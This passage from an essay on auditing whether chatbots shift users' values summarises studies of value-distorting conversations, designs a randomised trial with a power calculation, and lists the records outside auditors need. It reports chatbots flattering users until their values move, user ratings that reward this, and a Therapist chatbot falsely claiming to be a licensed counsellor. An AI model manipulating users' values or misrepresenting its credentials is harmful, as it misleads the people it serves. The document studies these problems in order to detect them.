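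Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). Severe potential for distorted value judgments and for distorted actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000. Rates were much higher in personal conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development.

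These figures measure the potential for harm, and some of the users may only have wanted advice. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, signs of actions that went against the user's own values in 0.018 per cent, and no signs of distorted value judgments. The last result is weak evidence that none occurred, because the method relies on users recognising the harm and saying so in the same conversation. The accountant would not do this, because she is happy with her new values.

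The ratings are also fairly rough. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A rater that called every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones. The analysis also treated each conversation separately. Fourteen months of talk about a father would appear as several hundred conversations, most of which might look harmless. Linking them would show the change better, but it would intrude further on the user's privacy.

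### Why satisfaction scores are not enough

Asking users whether they liked the conversation would be much cheaper, but their ratings may reward harm they haven't noticed. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average, whatever the kind of distortion, and so did those in which users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. The share was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, which often included regret, so ratings can reveal harm that users have noticed.

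People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and we don't know how they would have rated a different reply. But in Rahman and colleagues' controlled experiment, people's opinions of the chatbot also didn't predict their shift in values. Training may not correct the problem either. Sharma and colleagues tested a standard reward model on 360 prompts written to invite such replies, and the model neither favoured nor discouraged those replies much.

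### A trial that measures values

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether eight weeks of conversation with a chatbot changes how much weight people give to independence. The auditor recruits adults who are unsure how much contact to have with their parents and assigns them at random to two groups. One group talks with the chatbot for 20 minutes on three evenings a week. The other spends the same time writing privately about the same subject, guided by a fixed list of questions. Both groups think about their parents for equally long, so a difference between them is unlikely to come from reflection alone. (To find out whether an update has made a chatbot more influential, the auditor would use the previous version as the control.)

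Everyone fills in a values questionnaire before the eight weeks, at the end, and three months later. The questions differ each time but measure the same values, as in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues. Participants should stay off chatbots for a few days before the last questionnaire, which might otherwise measure the effect of a conversation from the night before.

The auditor also sets tasks unrelated to parents. Participants might divide a bonus between themselves and a colleague, advise a stranger who is thinking of leaving a religious community, and choose between two invented jobs. If the chatbot group favours independence only when the subject is parents, they have probably changed their minds about parents. If they favour it in the other tasks too, their values have probably shifted.

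Before the trial starts, the auditor should publish which result will count as the main one. The standard questionnaire covers 19 values. If the test for each had an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 62 per cent.

The number of people needed depends on d, the smallest shift the trial should be able to detect, in standard deviations:

n per group = 15.7/d²

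The 15.7 comes from two conventions. The trial should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real shift of size d (its power), and only a 5 per cent chance of reporting a shift when there is none. To meet both, d has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, the typical chance error in the measured difference. The 2.8 is 1.96 for the 5 per cent level plus 0.84 for the power. With n people in each group, the standard error is √(2/n), so d = 2.8 × √(2/n), which rearranges to n = 2 × 2.8²/d², or about 15.7/d².

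The trial needs about 98 people per group to detect a shift of 0.4, roughly what Rahman and colleagues found immediately after a conversation, and about 1,570 per group to detect a shift of 0.1. If a fifth of participants drop out, the auditor has to recruit about 1,960 per group for the smaller shift. Measuring values beforehand reduces these numbers. If people's first and last scores correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first score cuts the 1,570 to roughly 800.

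A shift of 0.1 standard deviations is too small to notice in one person, but across a population it could easily produce the rise imagined earlier, from 10 to 11 per cent of users breaking off contact with a parent. If people break off contact once their preference for independence passes a certain level, and that preference is normally distributed, shifting everyone by this amount raises the share from 10 to about 11.9 per cent. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026. If one in a hundred of them discussed a parent with a chatbot that had this effect, about 130,000 more people would break off contact. A company that ran a trial with 98 people per group would have only about an 11 per cent chance of detecting the shift, so finding no effect would be very weak evidence that there was none.

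The average shift can also be small when the effect on individuals is large. A chatbot that agrees with everyone might strengthen some people's wish for distance from their parents and other people's wish for closeness, and the two shifts would cancel out. The auditor should therefore also analyse people with different starting wishes separately, with the full number of participants in each analysis.

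Trials like this are slow. This one takes about five months, and the company may have replaced the model by then. Such trials also can't easily run as long as the accountant's conversations did.

### Evidence about how the values moved

Suppose the trial finds that the chatbot group now gives much more weight to independence. The chatbot may have helped people see that they were afraid of their parents. Or it may have praised every complaint until they could hardly stand them. The questionnaire would give the same result in both cases, because it can show that people's values moved but not whether the change was legitimate. No improvement to the questionnaire would fix this, so the auditor also needs evidence about the process:

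- consent: whether users knew beforehand that the conversations might change what they wanted, which the auditor should find out by asking them and not by reading the terms of service
- permission: whether the chatbot asked before challenging a goal, and whether it dropped the subject after a refusal
- disclosure: whether the chatbot had hidden instructions or the company stood to gain, and whether users knew about this and about any known leaning
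- ease of leaving: whether users could disagree, change the subject or say goodbye without pressure, and whether they still had other people to talk to

The auditor could add a third group to the trial, who use the same chatbot after learning which way it tends to lean. If their values shift much less, the influence probably depended partly on users not knowing about it. A similar shift wouldn't show that the influence was legitimate, since biased writing suggestions still changed people's attitudes after a warning.

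If users' values shift a lot after a poor process, the company should have to explain the shift, much as English courts require an explanation for a suspicious gift to a trusted adviser. A large shift after a good process may be fine, particularly if users asked for it, for example by seeking help to stop drinking. A poor process is a fault even if the trial finds no shift, because other users may be easier to influence.

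The auditor's own values can also affect the verdict, just as a therapist's values can affect how they rate a client's improvement. It would help if different people judged the process without knowing which way the values moved.

### Who can investigate, and what they need to see

If a client complains about a therapist, a licensing board can examine the records, ask the therapist to explain a decision, and suspend the therapist's licence. Iftikhar and colleagues contrast this with Therapist, a Character.AI chatbot that had taken part in more than 40 million conversations. It claimed to be a licensed counsellor but had no licence for a board to suspend, and a small notice told users to treat everything it said as fiction. The researchers suggest requiring certification for AI systems marketed for mental health, with regular audits and penalties.

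Laws in Illinois, California and the European Union already allow some action against AI companies, but a slow change in the values of a general assistant's users could fall outside all of them. Bengio and colleagues report that most efforts to manage AI risks are still voluntary, so outside auditors often depend on what a company chooses to show them.

The evidence is also harder to get. One client's records and testimony may be enough to show that a therapist pressed personal values on her, but one user's transcripts usually can't show that a chatbot has a leaning. Asking the chatbot to explain itself doesn't help much, since training can also change its explanations. Sharma and colleagues could do their study because Anthropic employed two of them. They published their classification prompts so that others could repeat the study, but another company would still have to provide the conversations.

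An outside auditor would need at least the following:

- the exact model, hidden instructions and memory settings that users had on each date (Weilnhammer and colleagues tested models through the developers' programming interfaces, without the features that consumers get)
- a record of what training rewarded, including the instructions to human judges
- the results of any experiments the company has run on its users, including effects on spending and time spent
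- a random sample of conversations that the auditor draws, with each user's conversations linked if the user agrees
- test accounts that the company can't recognise, and the right to publish without its approval

*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) points out that audit logs improve accountability but create privacy risks. Deleting conversations protects users' privacy but destroys evidence of slow change. To compare conversations over a year, Sharma and colleagues had to use ones that users had rated, because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. Potentially distorting conversations became more common over that year, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this was due to changes in the models, in who left ratings, or in how openly those people talked.

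A reasonable compromise would be a panel of several thousand users who agree to let an independent auditor store their conversations and measure their values twice a year, while the company deletes everyone else's conversations as usual. Volunteers may not be typical users, and they might talk differently because they know their conversations are being stored. But the auditor could follow the same people for fourteen months or longer and ask them along the way whether they had wanted to change.
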